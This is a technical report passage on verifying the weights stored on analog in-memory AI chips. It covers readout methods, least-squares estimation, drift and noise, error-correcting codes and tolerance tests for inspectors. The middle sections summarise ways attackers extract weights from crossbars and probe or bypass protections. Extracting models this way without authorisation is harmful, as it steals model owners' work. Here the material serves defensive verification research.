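Büchel and colleagues found a way to program a crossbar without accurate readings of individual devices. Their chip multiplies a batch of random inputs by its current weights. Software compares the outputs with the correct ones and calculates how each weight should change, and the chip applies pulses to make those changes. After many repetitions the errors become small. On two PCM cores, the method raised the accuracy of an image-recognition network from 84.75% to 86.01%.

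A manufacturer could use this method and leave out the precise ADCs that direct readout depends on. Anyone who can choose the crossbar's inputs and see its outputs could still work out its weights. The simplest way is to set one input to 1 and the rest to 0. In the 2 by 2 example, inputs of 1 and 0 give outputs of 1.0 and 0.2, which are the two weights attached to input 1.

IBM's simulation toolkit, aihwkit, treats running inputs through the array as the normal way to read a crossbar. It has a function that does this to give a realistic readout, and another that returns the simulated weights exactly, with a warning that real hardware could not do so. In *Analog Inference 1T1R? 1R?*, a thread on the toolkit's discussion page, a user named HeatPhoenix asked whether the toolkit assumes access to individual devices. The reply was that it usually does not, and that anyone reading the weights would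 have to use inputs with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, and accept some noise.

More inputs give a better estimate. Suppose someone applies K known input vectors x₁ to x_K and records the outputs y₁ to y_K. The least-squares estimate is the matrix Ŵ that comes closest to explaining all the outputs at once:

Ŵ = the W that minimizes Σ_k ‖y_k − W x_k‖²

Take output 1 of the example, whose weights are 1.0 and −0.5, and suppose that noise disturbs each measurement slightly:

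| Input 1 | Input 2 | Measured output | Output predicted by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

No pair of weights fits all three measurements exactly. The best fit is 1.01 and −0.50, which is closer to the true weights than the estimate from the first two measurements alone.

Each output of a HERMES core depends on 256 weights, so estimating them requires at least 256 different inputs. Le Gallo and colleagues used 2,048. At 520 ns each, those multiplications take about 1.1 milliseconds, close to the time for a direct readout, and a computer then has to solve the equations for the weights.

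A direct readout gives four conductances per cell, while least squares gives one net weight as it acts in a real multiplication, with hundreds of other devices switched on. Büchel and colleagues compared both against the target weights. The direct readout was closer to the target when they programmed the array with the conventional loop, and the least-squares estimate was closer when they used their own method. Which array held the declared weights more faithfully therefore depended on the method of measurement.

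The estimated weights also depend on the inputs used to measure them. Filippeschi and colleagues estimated the weights of a 16 by 16 array from four sets of inputs, then tested how well the estimates predicted its response to small images of handwritten digits. The errors were about 4% of a typical output when the weights were estimated from random inputs and about 3% when they were estimated from other digit images. Modeling interference between neighboring wires and voltage losses in the circuit reduced these errors to 2.3% and 1.5%. The team concluded that the "true" weight of a cell depends on the context. Their array encodes inputs as pulse lengths and is unusually sensitive to these effects, so the percentages may not apply to memristors.

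The verification rules should therefore fix the readout method and the inputs in advance, because a Prover who could choose them afterwards would pick whichever readout looked closest to the declaration.

### What could prevent a readout?

Some obstacles stop one method and leave the other usable. The entries below are inferences from how the circuits work.

| Obstacle | Direct readout | Least-squares estimate |
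|---|---|---|
| The chip can't select single devices | Impossible | Possible |
| The array has no selector transistors | Distorted by stray currents | Possible if the circuits control the voltage on every wire |
| The maker disables the read mode | Impossible | Possible if each array's outputs remain visible |
| Only the whole network's final outputs are visible | Possible if the read mode works | Impossible for individual arrays |
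| Calibration data or scale factors are missing | Gives counts but not weights | Gives weights with an unknown scale |

The stray currents, which engineers call sneak-path currents, can be large. Suppose an array has just the four positive devices from the 2 by 2 example and no transistors. To measure the 133 µS device, someone applies a voltage to row 2 and measures the current from column 1, leaving the other two wires unconnected. Some current also flows through the other three devices in series, which have conductances of 213, 153 and 233 µS. That path has a conductance of about 64 µS, so the reading is 197 µS, almost 50% too high. A transistor in each cell blocks this extra path.

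A manufacturer might disable the read mode to save power or protect customers' models. This is easier for a chip that will only ever run one model than for one in a data center, because data center operators will want to load new models and will need program-and-verify each time. With the read mode disabled, the least-squares method works only if someone can still see the outputs of each array. If only the network's final outputs are visible, an outsider could train a second network to imitate them, but it would not necessarily have the same weights.

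Designers also have a reason to simplify the ADCs, because converting signals adds overhead, which Ulmann and colleagues still count among the challenges of in-memory computing. *SNNGX* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an RRAM accelerator with no ADCs. It uses weights in binary form, which need no fine measurement. A chip that stored analog weights and had no ADCs would be much harder to read.

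Even perfect conductance readings are not yet weights, and HERMES uses a different conversion for each core:

w = G × W_max / G_max

W_max is the largest weight on a core, and G_max is the conductance that represents it. In Le Gallo and colleagues' experiments, G_max ranged from 40 to 160 counts, so a reading of 40 counts could represent the largest weight on one core and a quarter of the largest weight on another. Converting readings to weights requires W_max and G_max for each core, as well as the settings for the chip's digital corrections.

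In *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix–Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators*, Aktukmak and Roberts (2026) divide a weight among several cells, treat the cells like the digits of a number, and calculate the best base from the noise of the devices. If two cells hold 3 and 5, then with base 16 the weight is 3 × 16 + 5 = 53, but if both cells count equally it is 3 + 5 = 8. Someone who didn't know the base would get the wrong weight even if they measured both cells correctly.

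### Readable weights as a theft risk

Security researchers have studied readout mostly as a way to steal models. *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) points out that a crossbar calculates with its stored weights directly, so it can't keep them under ordinary digital encryption. The paper identifies the ADC used for program-and-verify as a weak spot, because it produces a digital reading of each cell. An attacker who captured these readings could copy the model to another chip without paying for its training.

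Lillis and colleagues distinguish "black box" attackers, who see only inputs and outputs, from "white box" attackers, who can also read individual conductances. An inspector who reads the weights has the same access as a white-box attacker, but with permission, so a defense against such attackers may also block inspectors.

*Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) proposes two protections. The first is a "keyed permutor", which uses a secret key to determine which row of the crossbar receives each input. The rows hold the weights in scrambled order, so the array looks meaningless to someone without the key. There are about 2^109 possible keys, too many to try one by one. The second protection adds two columns that hold a known pattern instead of weights, as a watermark that lets an owner show where a copied array came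 from.

In a simulated array of 256 by 128 devices, the protections increased delay by 5.5% and power use by 9.8%, and reduced the current in the columns by 8.8%. The permutor added 2.34% more transistors. These overheads are modest, but Rahman and Burleson tested the circuits with made-up weights and did not measure the effect on a trained network's accuracy. They also left variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature for later work.

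Huang and colleagues combine a similar shuffle with weights that suit only one chip. Every ADC has small, permanent manufacturing errors. The owner adjusts the network to compensate for one chip's errors, so a copy performs badly on other chips. Wong and colleagues instead flip a few carefully chosen bits of the stored weights and use a secret key to correct them during the calculation. In their simulations, flipping between 0.00005% and 0.016% of the bits ruined the network for anyone without the key.

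Defenses of this kind may not last. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2024 conference paper on breaking the defenses of in-memory chips with automated logic solvers. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) lists countermeasures as well as work on extracting weights by measuring a chip's power use.

### Can a protected chip admit an inspector?

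None of these schemes provides for an inspector. Huang and colleagues give the key only to the authorized user. But the designs do not appear to rule out inspection, and a Verifier with the declared model has an advantage over a thief.

The keyed permutor changes the order of the rows but not the values in each row. A Verifier who holds the reference weights could compare each scrambled row of the readout with every row of the reference and pair up the closest matches. For 128 rows this takes only 16,384 comparisons, and two unrelated rows of 128 weights are very unlikely to look alike. The Verifier could therefore confirm a match even though the scrambling would keep the model from a thief who has never seen it. The Verifier could also estimate the weights by least squares while the chip's own key is active. The permutor would then send each input to the right row, so the estimated weights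 would come out in their proper order without the Verifier learning the key.

The other protections require more cooperation. If the owner has adjusted the weights to one chip's ADCs, the Verifier needs separate reference weights for that chip and some assurance that the adjustment changed nothing important. If the owner has flipped some bits, the readout would match the reference almost everywhere even though the network it describes doesn't work, so the Verifier would have to apply the key before drawing any conclusion from a close match.

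A Prover may also object to handing over the weights. The two sides could instead do the comparison inside equipment they both trust, such as Shavit's cluster or a FlexHEG's guarantee processor, and release only the result. Ning's verify operation suggests that the comparison could even happen next to the array. But Ning's unit checks for writing errors and assumes an honest operator, so it would need much stronger protection to serve as evidence against a dishonest one.

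### What does a Verifier have to trust?

A readout is evidence only if the numbers came from the devices. In the HERMES experiments, a programmable chip on the test board controlled the system and exchanged data with an ordinary computer. This is fine in a laboratory, where the experimenters want accurate measurements, but a Prover who controlled the same equipment could discard the measurements and send numbers calculated from the declared file, with noise added to make them look real.

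To rule this out, the Verifier would need confidence in:

- the selection circuits, which must connect the devices whose addresses they report;
- the ADCs and their calibration settings, since a change in one ADC's gain would rescale every weight in its row;
- the digital circuits and firmware that collect the counts, and the link that carries them away;
- the record of scale factors and weight locations.

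A chip designed for verification could sign the counts as they leave the ADCs, so that the Verifier would not have to trust the test board or the host computer. Le Gallo and colleagues describe no such feature, and a research chip does not need one. The Verifier could also write a known pattern to a spare core and read it back. Spare cores may be available, since the image-recognition network on HERMES used only 40 of the 64. A correct result would show that the core can be read accurately, but a chip designed to give false readings could still do so for the cores that hold the model.

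Research on tampering offers limited help so far. Lillis and colleagues describe detecting probing and tampering in memristor hardware as a relatively open problem. They found very little work on hidden malicious circuits in memristor chips. In arrays without selector transistors, the effects of such a circuit can be hard to distinguish from ordinary sneak currents.

PCM and RRAM keep their weights without power, so inspectors could avoid some of these problems by picking chips at random, unplugging them and reading them on a trusted test board. Only the chip's own circuits would then be in doubt. Checking those circuits independently would require opening the package and probing inside. Huang and colleagues consider it difficult to touch a single memory cell without damaging its neighbors, and easier to probe the ADC's output. Lillis and colleagues suggest that chips could erase their weights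 when they detect tampering, in which case a careless inspection would destroy the evidence.

Wong and colleagues warn that because the conductances persist without power, an attacker can extract the weights from a stolen chip without powering up the system it came from. For this reason, Huang and colleagues keep the key that unscrambles their weights in SRAM, which loses it when the power goes off. An inspector who unplugged such a chip would also be left with scrambled weights, so they would need to obtain the key, and any scale factors held in temporary memory, before disconnecting it.

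## How closely does a readout match the weights that were written?

Analog chips currently store weights with an effective precision of about 3 to 5 bits, so a readout will differ noticeably from a declared file, which typically uses 8 or 16 bits per weight. An effective precision of b bits means that the errors are about as large as if someone had rounded every weight to one of 2^b evenly spaced values. For weights between −w_max and w_max, Karfakis and Gupta define it so that the typical (root-mean-square) error σ_w is

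σ_w = 2w_max / (√12 × 2^b)

Three bits therefore correspond to a typical error of about 7% of the largest weight, 4 bits to 3.6% and 5 bits to 1.8%. Most weights in a network are far smaller than the largest one. At 4 bits, a weight one-tenth the size of the largest has a typical error of more than a third of its own value.

Averaging reduces errors that vary from one reading to the next, but not errors that stay in the device. The k-th reading of a device at time t is

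r_k(t) = G_target + e_write + e_change(t) + n_k

e_write is the programming error, e_change is the change in the device since writing, and n_k is the noise in reading k. Averaging many readings reduces only the noise.

| Source of error | Random or lasting? | Does repeated reading reduce it? | What else helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Random during writing, lasting afterwards | No | Stricter writing, more devices per weight |
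| Fast read noise | Random | Yes | Longer measurements |
| Slow read noise | Random, but may last minutes or longer | Only if the readings are far apart in time | Special pulses that calm the device |
| Drift | Lasting, grows with age | No | Rescaling, rewriting |
| Read disturbance | Lasting, grows with use | No, reading adds to it | Lower read voltage, rewriting |
| Temperature change | Lasts until the temperature returns | No | Reading at a fixed temperature |
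| Faulty device | Lasting | No | Spare devices, a map of the faults |

### Errors from writing

HERMES stops adjusting a device once a reading falls within 4 counts of the target. With one device per weight, the largest weight corresponds to 80 counts. If the final readings spread evenly over the nine accepted values, the typical error is 2.6 counts, or 3.2% of the largest weight, equivalent to about 4 bits. Noise in the last reading makes the real error larger. For example, if a device is 7 counts too high but noise makes one reading look only 4 counts too high, the chip stops adjusting it and the 7-count error remains.

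Le Gallo and colleagues measured the result on all 64 cores. They wrote random weights W to each core and estimated the stored weights Ŵ by least squares. For each input x, they then split the error in the output into two parts:

- weight error: Ŵx − Wx
- residual error: y_measured − Ŵx

The weight error is the output error an ideal chip would produce if it held slightly wrong weights. The residual error comes from everything else, including momentary noise, leakage, voltage losses along the wires and uneven response in the ADCs. In the earlier least-squares example, a weight of 1.0 gave a measured output of 1.02, and the estimated weight was 1.01. The total error of 0.02 is therefore 0.01 weight error plus 0.01 residual error.

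With one device per weight, nearly all the error on HERMES was weight error, and the chip calculated about as accurately as a digital one with 3-bit weights. Using up to two devices per weight reduced the weight error for every weight except zero and raised the precision to between 3 and 4 bits. The residual error then became noticeable, partly because larger currents reached a less even part of the ADCs' range. The image-recognition network's accuracy rose only from 92.23% to 92.81%.

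Most of the difference between a HERMES readout and the declared weights would therefore come from the devices themselves, which hold slightly different weights from those declared. A better measurement would only show this difference more clearly.

### Noise between readings

If each reading has independent noise with a typical size of σ, the average of K readings has an error of

σ / √K

Four times as many readings halve the error. With noise of 2 counts, 100 readings bring it down to 0.2 counts.

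This rule fails for real devices because some of their noise is slow. *Thousands of conductance levels in memristors monolithically integrated on CMOS*, by Rao, Tang and colleagues, reports that fluctuating readings came mainly from random telegraph noise, in which the current jumps unpredictably between two or more levels. Microscope scans showed small, incomplete conducting paths beside the main path through the device. The team's calculations suggest that a nearby defect can trap an electron, whose charge blocks such a path until the electron escapes.

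A hundred consecutive readings of one HERMES device would take 77 microseconds. If an electron stays trapped for a minute, all hundred will contain the same error. A simple model separates the fast and slow noise:

σ_average² = σ_fast² / K + σ_slow²

With fast noise of 2 counts and slow noise of 1 count, a single reading has a typical error of 2.24 counts. The error falls to 1.02 counts after 100 readings, and another 9,900 readings reduce it only to 1.00.

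PCM has a similar problem. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) describes PCM read noise as typically "1/f" noise, which is stronger at lower frequencies. A longer measurement averages out the fast fluctuations but also picks up slower ones. Taking the readings hours apart would help, but the device would drift in the meantime.

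Rounding also limits accuracy. HERMES gives single-device readings in whole counts, so if the noise is much smaller than one count, every reading of a device is the same. Repeating the measurement then doesn't remove the rounding error, which can be as large as half a count.

Rao and colleagues reduced some of the noise by applying small voltage pulses that either removed or completed the incomplete paths, leaving the main path almost unchanged. *Benchmarking stochasticity behind reproducibility* (2024) describes a similar treatment for tantalum-oxide memristors, with voltages too low to switch the device. In those experiments, a device's noise varied from one write to the next about as much as it varied between devices. A Verifier therefore can't measure a device's noise at the factory and rely on the result after the owner loads a new model. Applying the pulses during an inspection would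 be risky, because they could alter the conductances that the Verifier came to measure.

### Drift

After a write, the disordered material in a PCM device slowly conducts less. Le Gallo and colleagues use the standard drift law:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^(−ν)

G(t₀) is the conductance first measured at time t₀ after writing, and ν (nu) is the drift exponent. A larger ν means faster drift.

Suppose three devices all measure 10 µS one minute after writing and have illustrative drift exponents of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. After a year (525,600 minutes), the device with the 0.05 exponent falls to 10 × 525,600^(−0.05) = 5.2 µS.

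| Age | ν = 0.04 | ν = 0.05 | ν = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10.0 µS | 10.0 µS | 10.0 µS |
| 1 hour | 8.5 µS | 8.1 µS | 7.8 µS |
| 1 day | 7.5 µS | 7.0 µS | 6.5 µS |
| 1 year | 5.9 µS | 5.2 µS | 4.5 µS |
| 1 year, after rescaling | 11.3 µS | 9.9 µS | 8.7 µS |

Drift slows with age because it depends on the ratio of the two times. The middle device loses 30% in the first day, but between a year and a year plus a week it loses only 0.1%. Two readouts of an old chip will therefore differ much less from each other than either differs from the original weights.

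The usual correction multiplies all the results from a core by one number. In the example, the average after a year is 5.2 µS, so the multiplier is 10 / 5.2, or about 1.92. This restores the average to 10 µS but leaves one device 13% too high and another 13% too low. On HERMES, rescaling each core likewise removed part of the loss, but the weight error kept growing because ν varies between devices and depends on the conductance.

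A Verifier could do better with two trusted readouts from known times, t₁ and t₂, because they would give each device its own exponent:

ν = −ln(G(t₂) / G(t₁)) / ln(t₂ / t₁)

Noise in the two readouts would limit how far ahead the method could predict. The method would also fail if the owner rewrote the device in between, so the Verifier would need a reliable record of when the chip last wrote its weights.

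RRAM cells also change after they are written. Karfakis and Gupta simulated both technologies with the weights of an image-recognition model. They based their simulation of RRAM on measurements another team published in 2025. Their main RRAM setting subtracts a reference column that ages along with the weights, which cancels much of the shared change.

| Simulated device | 1 second | 1 hour | 1 day | 5 days |
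|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCM, with rescaling | 4.62 bits | 4.44 bits | 4.27 bits | 4.17 bits |
| RRAM, written to within 0.2% | 5.17 bits | 4.36 bits | 4.14 bits | 4.03 bits |
| RRAM, written to within 2% | 4.50 bits | 4.07 bits | 3.91 bits | 3.83 bits |

Writing RRAM ten times more strictly gives an advantage of 0.67 bits one second after the write, but only 0.20 bits after five days. An accurate write is therefore weak evidence that a later readout will be accurate.

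Precision also varies widely between conductance values, which these averages don't show. At the worst value, the simulated PCM had only 1.86 bits of precision after five days, equivalent to an error of about 16% of the largest weight. Rescaling can improve the average while making the worst case less precise. In an RRAM setting with a fixed reference, one common multiplier raised the average precision after five days from 3.91 to 4.04 bits but reduced the precision at the worst conductance from 3.89 to 1.66 bits.

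Changing the device's design can reduce drift. Syed and colleagues added a thin carbon film, called a liner, beneath the phase-change material. The liner conducts better than the disordered material, which drifts, so much of the current during a reading flows through the liner instead. One version of the design had a median drift exponent of 0.006. At that exponent, a device would lose about 8% of its conductance between one minute and one year, compared with 48% for the middle device in the example.

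### Temperature, reading and faults

The conductance of disordered PCM rises with temperature in proportion to exp(−E_a / k_B T), where T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and E_a is an energy that depends on the material. Syed and colleagues measured an E_a of 0.29 electronvolts for their phase-change material and found that the liner reduced it to about 0.10. Warming a fully disordered device from 25 to 35 °C would therefore raise its conductance by about 44% without the liner and 13% with it. Such devices conduct little, so the absolute error is relatively small, but a Verifier should still record the temperature of every readout.

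Reading gradually wears RRAM devices, an effect called read disturbance. It affects only devices in a high-resistance state and lowers their resistance (Diware, Yaldagard and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamic Detection and Mitigation of Read-disturb for Accurate Memristor-based Neural Networks*). Currents in the array therefore rise, whereas drift in PCM makes them fall. Lower read voltages do less damage but give a weaker signal. Diware and colleagues simulated reads at 0.5 and 0.6 V, while HERMES uses 0.2 V for single devices.

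Their remedy monitors the column in each array that is most exposed to this effect. A digital circuit recalculates the column's output from a stored copy of its weights. If the two outputs differ, the chip shifts the thresholds its ADC uses to digitize the currents, and when it can't shift them any further, it requests a rewrite. In simulation, this raised accuracy on a test of handwritten characters from 33% to 66%, while using 2.2% more energy and 23.6% more area per array. The design corrects the outputs without restoring the conductances, so an inspector would need to know the thresholds in use to interpret a readout.

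Some cells can't be programmed across the full conductance range. On 63 of HERMES's 64 cores, more than 99% of cells could reach both a conductance below 5 counts and one above 50. On the remaining core, 98.4% could. Each core has 65,536 cells, so up to about 650 could have failed this test on each of the 63 cores, and about 1,050 failed on the remaining one. A cell that fails may still be usable for some weights. For example, a cell that can't get above 45 counts can hold a small weight but not a large one.

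Unlike noise, faults stay in the same place. A Verifier could record them by writing test patterns to the chip before the owner loads a model. Without that record, a Prover could blame a suspicious difference on a faulty cell.

### Memristors with thousands of levels

Some papers report far more precise devices than these. The record figures describe single devices, not whole arrays.

Rao and colleagues set one memristor to 2,048 conductance levels (11 bits), from 50 to 4,144 µS in steps of 2 µS, using off-chip circuits to write and read them. They also programmed a whole 256 by 256 array, but only to 64 levels, because the chip's own converters had only 6 bits. The abstract of the published version, *Thousands of conductance levels in memristors integrated on CMOS*, mentions the 2,048 levels and the 256 by 256 arrays in the same sentence, so a reader could easily assume that the whole array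 reached 2,048 levels.

The experiment still shows that memristors themselves can be much more precise than today's chips. But the team watched neighboring levels for only 1,000 seconds each, which is little evidence of whether a snapshot would still match when an inspector checks it months later. The highest levels would also be hard to use in a large array. At 0.2 V, a device at 4,144 µS passes about 0.8 milliamperes, so 256 of them on one wire would pass about 0.2 amperes. Syed and colleagues want conductances below 50 µS, to save energy and limit voltage losses in the wires.

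*Linear symmetric self-selecting 14-bit kinetic molecular memristors* (2024) reports 16,520 levels, or 14 bits, in a device made from a ruthenium compound. The researchers also built a 64 by 64 crossbar and used it for calculations.

More ordinary RRAM has far fewer levels. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) survey devices for training neural networks in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States*. They list RRAM with between 4 and 50 states and put the practical limit at around 4 bits. They list 200 states for PCM and 7,100 for one electrochemical device, but they don't consider the electrochemical technology mature. They calculate these counts by dividing a device's conductance range by the smallest change that one pulse makes. Program-and-verify can sometimes reach more states by varying the pulses, so the counts are not a firm limit on what a chip can store.

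| Device | What the researchers tested | Result | Readout circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES PCM, 2022 | 64 cores, 16.8 million devices | 3 to 4 effective bits | On the chip |
| Rao and colleagues' RRAM, 2023 | One device | 2,048 levels (11 bits) | Off the chip |
| The same RRAM | 256 by 256 array | 64 levels (6 bits) | On the chip |
| Molecular memristor, 2024 | Device, plus a 64 by 64 array | 16,520 levels (14 bits) per device | Not part of the comparison |
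| Syed and colleagues' PCM, August 2026 | 10 by 8 array | Over 5 effective bits | Not part of the comparison |

The number of levels is how many settings someone can tell apart in a test, while effective bits measure the error in the stored weights or in a calculation. Syed and colleagues' result is the closest to a direct improvement on HERMES. They report over 5 bits of precision in full matrix-vector multiplications, compared with the 3 to 4 bits typical of earlier systems. However, their array had only 80 devices, and a chip with millions would have longer wires and more variation between devices.

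*A self-compliant selector-free memory with functional bismuth ferrite* (2026) reports a more modest 16 clearly separate levels, or 4 bits, which it describes as comparable to leading oxide-based memristors.

*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) estimates that thermal noise alone would allow about 930 levels in its proposed memristor design, but that drift and programming noise reduce this to about 256, or 8 bits. If the levels are closer together than the spread caused by drift, they merge before the next rewrite.

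### Buying precision with more devices

A chip can also store each weight more precisely by using several devices. If n equal devices share a weight and their errors are independent, the total conductance grows in proportion to n but the total error grows only in proportion to √n, so the relative error falls by a factor of √n. Using two devices instead of one adds half a bit of precision, which fits the improvement on HERMES. Each full extra bit takes four times as many devices.

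Giving the devices unequal importance is more efficient. *Programming memristor arrays with arbitrarily high precision for analog computing*, published in *Science* in 2024, describes a method in which each new device corrects the errors of those before it. Suppose the target is 0.500:

1. The first device ends up at 0.530, which is 0.030 too high.
2. The second device counts for one-tenth as much, so its target is −0.30. It ends up at −0.27, and the total becomes 0.530 − 0.027 = 0.503.
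3. The third device counts for one-hundredth as much, so its target is also −0.30. It ends up at −0.28, and the total becomes 0.5002.

The researchers used the method on a memristor chip to solve scientific problems with high precision. Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to training, in which whole arrays learned to correct one another's errors.

This method corrects programming errors but not later changes in the first device. If that device drifts by 0.03 after the chip has written the others, the weight is wrong by 0.03 again. A readout soon after writing could therefore match the declared weights very closely, but a readout a month later might be little better than one from a chip that uses a single device per weight.

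Storing one bit per device avoids this problem, because each device needs only two widely separated states. Most HERMES cells could reach both less than 5 counts and more than 50. With a threshold halfway between, a reading could be wrong by more than 20 counts and still give the right bit. The chip would need spare devices or error-correcting codes for the faulty cells, but it could then return exactly the bits written to it, and the Verifier could use an ordinary hash. It would also need occasional rewriting, because read disturbance can eventually push a device past the threshold, as Diware and colleagues' simulations of one-bit devices showed.

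The drawback is that this takes more devices. Without spares, an 8-bit weight needs eight devices instead of the four HERMES uses, and a 16-bit weight needs sixteen. At 8 bits, Phi-4's 14 billion weights would need 112 billion devices instead of 56 billion.

On complete chips, storing one bit per device may reduce speed rather than take up more space. Le Gallo and colleagues compare HERMES with a 2021 RRAM chip that stores one bit per device and holds 524,000 8-bit weights on 6 square millimeters. The RRAM chip holds about three times as many weights per square millimeter as HERMES, whose ADCs and digital circuits take up much of the chip. But HERMES performs about 70 times as many operations per second per square millimeter, even in its slower, more precise mode.

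## If two readouts differ, how can a verifier confirm the weights?

A Verifier can confirm that a readout is close to the declared weights, and a close match is strong evidence of which model the chip holds. It doesn't prove that the Prover left the model unaltered, because any check that accepts honest errors also accepts deliberate changes of the same size. More widely spaced conductance levels, error-correcting codes and secure sketches can each make exact hash comparison usable again, while a tolerance test doesn't need a hash. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on a crossbar against a dishonest owner, so the crossbar figures below come from calculations.

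### Why an exact hash fails

Suppose a chip aims to store each weight at one of several evenly spaced levels, and the Verifier rounds every reading to the nearest level before hashing. Small errors then disappear. But one wrong level changes the whole hash, so all N weights have to round correctly. If each weight independently has a chance p of rounding to the wrong level, the chance of a match is

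(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

where Np is the expected number of wrong levels.

On the HERMES chip, Le Gallo and colleagues let the largest weight on a core reach 160 ADC counts when two devices share a weight. If the weights take fifteen evenly spaced levels between −160 and +160 counts, the levels are 22.9 counts apart, and a reading rounds to the wrong level when its error exceeds 11.4 counts. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 counts, the probability of this is about 0.00014, or about 580 of the chip's 4,194,304 weights.

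| Typical error | Expected wrong levels | Chance that the hash matches |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 counts (3 effective bits) | 1.35 million | Effectively zero |
| 5.8 counts (4 effective bits) | 200,000 | Effectively zero |
| 3 counts | 580 | About 10^−254 |
| 2.5 counts | 20 | 1 in 660 million |
| 2 counts | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1.9 counts | 0.008 | 99% |

Cutting the error from 3 counts to 2 makes a match probable instead of impossible. The required accuracy depends little on the size of the model. A model with 14 billion weights, such as Phi-4, would need an error of about 1.6 counts for a 99% chance of a match. But HERMES's measured precision of 3 to 4 effective bits corresponds to errors three to six times too large.

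Rounding works only if the chip programs each weight to the middle of a level. If weights could lie anywhere in the range, some would always be close to a boundary between levels. Two readouts of the same chip, each with noise of just 0.1 counts, would then assign different levels to about 20,000 weights.

Errors in real devices are also less regular than a bell curve. A hash depends on the rare errors that are four to six times the typical size, which are the hardest to predict. *Edge AI without Compromise* (2021), which describes an RRAM chip, reports that conductances spread away from their targets after programming ends, although more rounds of programming reduce the spread. Drift can move a weight further. In the earlier PCM example, the error after a year and rescaling was 13%. For a weight at 160 counts, that is about 21 counts, or nearly a whole level.

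Faulty devices are worse still, because if even one has to hold a conductance level it can't reach, the hash check fails every time, however accurate the other cells are. Up to about 42,000 of HERMES's cells failed the test of their conductance range.

### Fewer, wider levels

The simplest remedy is to space the levels further apart. With errors of 3 counts, nine levels would give more than a 99.9% chance of an exact match. At 4 effective bits the chip could use only five levels, and at 3 effective bits only three. These numbers are low because effective bits measure the typical error, whereas a hash depends on the largest of four million errors.

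Devices can be faulty even when their conductance states are widely spaced. The crossbar in *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance* (2024) used just four states, and the tuning procedure still failed for some devices.

A chip can use as few as two levels. *In-Memory and Error-Immune Differential RRAM Implementation of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an array that stores each binary weight in a pair of devices and compares the two. This reduced errors about as well as an error-correcting code with the same number of cells, with much less circuitry.

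The network has to work with only a few conductance levels, and the Prover has to declare the weights rounded to those levels. A hash of the original 16-bit file would never match a hash of the rounded weights.

### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds redundant values that help a decoder find or repair errors. A simple code for a crossbar adds one column whose weights are the sums of the weights in the other columns. For any input, the added column's output should equal the sum of the other outputs. A discrepancy reveals an error but not its location, and finding the location requires more columns. *Fault-Tolerant Dot-Product Engines* (Roth, 2017) presents codes that detect and correct errors when a crossbar multiplies whole numbers.

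Later codes allow for analog noise. *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between small errors that affect many cells, such as those from programming noise, and rare large errors, such as those from stuck cells. The decoder tolerates errors up to a limit δ and must locate every error above a higher limit Δ, as long as there aren't too many large errors.

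In one example, a code stores the value 0 in 12 places, with δ = 1 and Δ = 4. The readings are 5, 4.5, 2.6 and 2, followed by eight zeros. The decoder identifies the first three as faulty. It does not flag the reading of 2, because the true value could be 1, which would put that reading within the tolerance.

Such codes find faulty cells but leave the small errors in place. To get an exact hash, the Verifier would still need levels spaced far enough apart for rounding to remove those errors.

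According to the 2019 paper on binary weights, conventional error correction would ruin the benefits of in-memory computing, because the chip would need many copies of a large decoding circuit. A Verifier could decode the readout in software instead, so the chip would need only the extra devices and not the decoding circuits.

### Secure sketches

A secure sketch keeps the redundant data outside the array. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues developed the idea in *Fuzzy Extractors* (2008) for noisy secrets such as fingerprints and iris scans. One procedure computes a helper string, s, from the original reading, w. A second procedure recovers w exactly from s and any later reading that differs from w in at most t places.

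Their code-offset construction shows how. Take a toy code with two valid words, 000 and 111, and an original reading of 110:

1. Pick a valid word at random, say 111. It differs from the reading only in the last bit, so the sketch is 001.
2. A later reading has one wrong bit: 100.
3. Flip the bit that the sketch marks, which gives 101.
4. Find the nearest valid word, 111.
5. Flip the marked bit again, which gives back 110.

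The Verifier can then hash the recovered string and compare the result with the declared hash. If the later reading had two wrong bits, the procedure would recover the wrong string and the hash would not match.

A fuzzy extractor adds a step that turns the recovered string into a nearly random secret key. The helper data reveals almost nothing about the key. A verifier who only wants to compare hashes doesn't need a secret key, so a secure sketch is enough.

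On HERMES, 4 bits could represent each of the 15 levels. In a Gray code, neighboring levels differ in one bit, so 580 wrong levels would mean 580 wrong bits among 16.8 million. Dodis and colleagues' PinSketch method needs about t log₂(n + 1) bits to correct t errors among n bits. Allowing for 700 errors would take 700 × 24 = 16,800 bits, or about 2 kilobytes for the whole chip.

This works well only when errors are rare. At 4 effective bits, correcting 200,000 errors would take 4.8 million bits, more than a quarter the size of the weights. At 3 effective bits, the sketch would be larger than the weights.

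### Tolerance tests

A tolerance test measures the distance between the readout Ŵ and the reference weights W, much as Shavit's ε test does for repeated training. The chip passes if

‖Ŵ − W‖ ≤ ε

If each of HERMES's 4,194,304 weights has a typical error of 3 counts, the expected distance is 3 × √4,194,304 = 6,144 counts. The limit has to be somewhat higher, or many chips with the correct weights would fail.

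The Verifier can set the limit by experiment. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying how someone trained a model, reruns short segments of training. If a segment starts with weights w, the rerun ends with ŵ and the original record ends with w′, the relative error is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

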